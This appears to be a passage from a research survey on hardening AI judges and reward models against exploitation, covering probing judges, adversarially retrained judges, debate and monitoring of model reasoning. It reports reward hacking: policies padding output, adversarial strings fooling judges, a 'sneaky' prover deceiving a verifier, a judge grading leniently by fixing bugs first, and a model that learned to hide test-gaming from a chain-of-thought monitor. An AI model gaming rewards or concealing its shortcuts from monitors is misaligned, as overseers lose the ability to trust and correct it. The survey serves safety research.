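Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that did not learn. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this gave a slightly higher share of correct facts than the trained critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%), partly because the policy said less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts, fewer than the untrained model's 19.6, whereas the trained critic raised the number to 21.6. A reward for accuracy encourages saying little, whereas rubrics encourage padding because they reward coverage.

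The method depends on the external check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's results with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. Wikipedia is enough to check a date of birth, but there is no such source for checking whether medical advice buries its main point. That would require another judge, which could make the same errors as the judges Mahmoud and colleagues tested.

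## Can a judge be made harder to fool?

Developers can make a judge resist particular tricks, but nobody has yet shown a defence that also stops new ones. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, and each covered one task or a few models. The approaches below give the judge better evidence, add a second judge, or train the judge on tricks that have already worked.

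### A judge that uses the web page

A judge that reads a web page's code and looks at screenshots cannot tell whether a menu opens. Qwen Team first built such a judge, which scored pages against a checklist of about 26 items. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. Models trained against such judges wrote more and more styling code and JavaScript, which raised their scores without improving the pages.

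The team's interactive judge tests the page by using it. A model reads the request and the page's structure, then writes a complete list of actions, such as filling in a form and pressing a button. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen. Extra code that has no effect in the browser doesn't change the recording. A second model scores frames from the recording, along with the code, against the checklist. Policies trained with this judge scored higher on new requests, and their pages did not get longer.

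The team also had the judge pick the best of four pages for each request and trained a Qwen model on those pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on an automatic benchmark. The team also runs the interactive judge on that benchmark, so the human evaluation is the more independent evidence.

Writing all the actions in advance takes less compute than having a model choose each click after seeing the result of the last, but the plan cannot adapt if, say, an unexpected pop-up covers a button. The judge is also poor at assessing qualities that people notice at once, such as whether an animation feels smooth.

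### Looking behind the screenshot

Agents that operate a computer pose a similar problem, because the proof of success may be in a saved file or a setting that no screenshot shows. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, built a judge that lists the conditions a finished task should meet and checks each one by running commands, opening files or clicking. In one case, an agent had updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old numbers. A judge that saw only screenshots marked the task as failed, while the new judge opened the file and found the right values.

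They compared judges on 321 recorded attempts at desktop tasks, using a script written for each task to establish whether it had succeeded. The last three columns follow from their counts:

| Judge | Accuracy | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best screenshot judge | 78.8% | 65.5% | 6.0% | 0.60 |
| Probing judge, Qwen3.6 35B | 85.0% | 79.6% | 9.8% | 0.70 |
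| Probing judge, GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 76.2% | 5.1% | 0.71 |
| Probing judge, GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 4.7% | 0.73 |

The judge improved almost entirely by accepting good work that the screenshots did not show. It accepted nearly the same share of bad attempts as before with the GPT models and a larger share with Qwen3.6, so probing gave the judge better information without making it much harder to fool. Most of the remaining errors came from badly chosen conditions, such as those based on too literal a reading of the request.

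Probing also uses many more tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 tokens per verdict with screenshots alone and an average of 59,500 when it probed, although half of the verdicts with probing took fewer than 15,000. But probing lets developers train on tasks for which nobody has written a script. A policy trained with the Qwen3.6 judge solved 34.0% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, compared with 34.9% for one trained with exact scripts. A policy trained on automatically generated tasks, which had no scripts, solved 33.5%.

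A probing judge has to decide what to check and when to stop. If a task requires notes on every slide, finding one slide without notes is enough to fail it. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-5.4 requesting a slide-by-slide comparison instead and never reaching a verdict. They used reinforcement learning to train a small judge to make these choices, while a separate model carried out the checks. Verdicts reached without probing received a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong. The judge had only one try at each finished task, because probing changes the state of the computer.

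The judge trained only on desktop tasks. This is how often each judge agreed with the exact scripts:

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, given examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

The trained judge used roughly half as many tokens for probing as GPT-5.4, but the benefit to the policy is uncertain. With four attempts per task, the policy solved 123 of 280 tasks before training, 128 after training with the prompted judge and 132 after training with the trained one. The four-task difference between the two judges could easily be due to chance.

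Results also depend heavily on the model behind the judge. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge checking whether an agent had silenced notifications found one still on the desktop and ran several commands to confirm the failure. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that this method raised accuracy on a version of OSWorld from 84.7% to 92.9%. Wang and colleagues measured only 65.3% for the same method with a 4-billion-parameter model on their own set of desktop attempts.

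### A judge for whole codebases

Some coding agents now write complete projects from a description, and checking one project can take hundreds of tests. Qwen Team built a judge for these projects that turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives the project an overall score. The team compared the judge's scores with those from human-written test suites on 104 projects, with up to four attempts at each.

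The first versions of the judge made mistakes that a careless human reviewer might make. They read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a program that would not start. Some fixed bugs before grading the code, or argued that a failed test did not matter. After the team rewrote the instructions to prevent each mistake, the judge picked the best attempt 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. But more rules can also make a judge worse. A further version, which added long lists of forbidden commands, picked the best attempt 59.6% of the time.

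The team then used a judge of this kind to choose training examples for a smaller Qwen model. Its score on a test of writing whole projects was 11.4 before training:

| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| 9,139 chosen at random | 21.6 |
| 9,139 chosen by the judge | 23.5 |
| All 19,050 | 24.8 |

A model trained on the examples the judge chose scored 1.9 points higher than one trained on randomly chosen examples, but a model trained on all the examples scored higher still. The 1.9-point gap is also weak evidence, because that last model's score moved from 23.1 to 21.2 and then to 24.8 during training.

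### Adding a learned score to the tests

A policy that fails the tests on every attempt learns nothing from them, even if some attempts came close. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, add a second signal to fill this gap. Their reward model reads the full record of an agent's work, without running the code, and estimates the probability $s$ that the agent solved the problem. The reward is

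$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \end{cases}$$

A change that passes scores at least 1 and one that fails scores at most 1, so a failed change cannot outscore a successful one, however well the policy learns to raise the reward model's score. A failed change can still outscore other failed changes, so the policy has some room to game the reward on problems it never solves.

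On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with both signals solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. On four other coding benchmarks, the gain was 1.5 to 2.5 points. The reward model alone did about as well as the tests alone on those four.

A reward model can be good at picking the best of several attempts and still be bad for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that were almost equally good at picking, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady with the first, but the policy trained with the second collapsed. Picking the best attempt requires only the top score to be right, while training uses every score. The second version was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones in general, and it was poorly calibrated, meaning its scores were a bad guide to how often the agent had succeeded. On the four other benchmarks, a policy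 trained with a poorly calibrated model solved about half as many problems as the one trained with both signals.

A developer can also restrict when the learned score counts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Agrawal and colleagues in which a small policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when its only reward came from a model that scores reasoning steps. Using the step scores only when every attempt had failed the answer check avoided this drop. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends running the code wherever that takes few resources and using other scores only as a supplement.

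The two signals are less independent than they seem, because the reward model learned from attempts that tests had labelled and may have learned the tests' mistakes. Panels of language models have a similar weakness, because the models' errors tend to coincide.

### Retraining the judge on what fools it

Developers can also look for tricks that fool the judge and train it to reject answers that use them. Li and colleagues did this after a judge's mistakes had made several training runs collapse. They looked for short strings that would make the judge accept a wrong answer, searching among text the judge was likely to produce. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, such strings got the judge to accept more than 90% of wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the judge to reject answers containing the strings and repeated the training.

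Gupta and Joshi report that the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 655 to 42. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the retrained judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

The policies did not find these remaining tricks, probably because a deliberate search is much more thorough than ordinary training. Also, a trick that works at most 31% of the time increases reward only on problems that the policy rarely solves. The results come from one pairing of policy and judge, so the collapses might return with a stronger policy or harder problems.

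Zhao and colleagues used a simpler version of this remedy for the near-empty answers that had fooled their judges. They cut answers off after the opening words, labelled the fragments as wrong and trained a judge on them. The new judge accepted only about 0.1% of near-empty answers, but they did not test whether a policy trained against it would learn to fool it in another way.

### How often a trusted check is needed

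If a reliable check is too expensive to use on every output, a developer can use it on some. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this by replacing a flawed judge with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect judge every 10 steps was enough to keep training from stalling, though training was still slower than usual. Preventing a collapse required the perfect judge every second step, or 250 steps in a run of 500, and even then the policy kept writing the phrase that fooled the flawed judge.

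Limited checking can be more effective when it is targeted. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that trained on their own most common answers and collapsed because those answers were often wrong. Providing the correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented this when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. Xu and colleagues asked a small model for a second opinion only when a rule-based checker rejected an answer, because such checkers' mistakes are usually rejections of correct answers. This improved the policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

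Outside benchmarks, the trusted check may be what happens to the work afterwards. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a model that scores coding agents' work without running it. The developers tested it by how often it scored a successful piece of work above an unsuccessful one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | Successful work scored higher |
|---|---|
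| Benchmark problems | 45–48% |
| Whether people merged the code | 58% |
| Whether the code was still in use later | 69% |

The benchmark-trained models were useless on real work, and reward models like SWE-RM that learn from benchmark-style tasks may have the same problem. Later outcomes were available for only about 4% of the work, so OpenHands also trained the model to recognise 24 features of an agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request. The outcomes are also imperfect, since bad code can survive if nobody looks at it.

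### Learning from users' replies

Qwen Team used people's replies to a coding assistant as a check. A user who writes "no, revert it" has rejected the assistant's work, while one who moves on to the next request has probably accepted it. The team collected 125,528 conversations that senior engineers at the company had with the assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral and quoted the words that justified the label. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, so more than three-quarters gave no clear signal.

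The team trained one model to imitate all of the assistant's responses equally and another to make approved responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. The second model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for the first, and 28.1% of an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. Leaving out the rejected responses made the results worse, because those responses still contained useful examples of how to work on code.

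These gains are larger than most in this section, and the SWE-bench score does not depend on a model's judgment. But the users were experts who could see when code failed, while people asking for medical advice often cannot tell whether it is wrong. The method also needs a language model to interpret each reply, so it still relies on a judge, though one with the easier task of recognising a complaint.

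### Setting models against each other

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having an opposing model look for flaws in an answer, so that the judge doesn't have to find them itself. In this method, called debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge decides who won. Debate relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

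Debate has worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about stories that the judge had not read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

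A dishonest debater can also build an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by proving that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The result is theoretical, and the assumptions may not hold for questions such as whether an essay is good.

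A prover–verifier game trains the judge alongside the models it judges. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that a small judge accepted, a "sneaky" one learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it, and the judge learned to tell them apart. Over several rounds, the judge became harder to fool and people found the helpful solutions easier to check. However, the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, and training the judge required known answers.

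The critic that Wu and colleagues trained on biographies is closely related, but it relied on Wikipedia to check whether claims were true. There is little evidence that contests between models produce a better policy on tasks with neither known answers nor an outside source to check against.

### Penalising a model for admitting its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of gaming. If the reward also depends on what they find, the model can learn to hide its shortcuts.

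Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, while honest work succeeds 40% of the time and earns 0.4 on average. With a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut, taking it openly earns 0.5, but taking it silently still earns 1. Raising the penalty does not help, because it never applies to the silent version.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI observed this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of gaming in its written reasoning. With enough training, the model still gamed the tests but no longer revealed this in its reasoning, so the monitor missed most cases. They therefore advise developers not to apply strong training pressure to a model's written reasoning.

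Penalising actions is safer than penalising words, because an agent cannot look up a published fix without opening a file or a web page. The monitor that Qwen Team used in training on software tests penalised actions rather than words.

Another approach is to penalise signs of gaming inside the network. Gupta and Joshi describe how Wu and Tang identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, then reduced the reward for outputs that showed it. In a small model, the share of outputs that gamed the tests fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The rise in real solutions shows that the model was not merely hiding its shortcuts better.

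A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the monitor out of the reward, using it only to find out that something is wrong, and then repairing the judge or the task. One such auditing agent, which was not told about the judge, flagged all six CHERRL runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias.

### Does the judge need continual rebuilding?

Qwen Team argues that developers must keep improving the judge for as long as the policy improves. Its experiments show that better judges help, but do not test this claim directly. The team kept adding new tricks to its monitor's list, but compared the updated monitor with no monitor at all, so the effect of the updates is unknown. It reports no need to rebuild the interactive judge during training, and it leaves updating the codebase judge alongside the policy to future work. Li and colleagues retrained their judge only once, and that was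 enough to prevent the collapses in their runs.

There is better evidence that a judge can become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used a policy's most common answer as the answer key. Within about 260 steps, the rewards' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 48%, while the reward itself kept rising. New strings also fooled Li and colleagues' retrained judge, which shows that one repair does not remove every weakness.

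Rebuilding a judge is also risky. The codebase judge got worse when the team added more rules, and a poorly calibrated reward model can ruin a policy even if it passes the usual test. Each new version should therefore be checked before it is used in training, preferably on the current policy's outputs and against evidence other than another model's verdicts. Reddy M and Karmakar's small experiment supports using such evidence, since retraining a judge on the results of running programs helped more than retraining it on a language model's verdicts.

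These results support checking the judge regularly and repairing it when it fails. It is still unclear whether the judge should also change on a fixed schedule, because nobody has compared the two approaches over a long training run on open-ended tasks.
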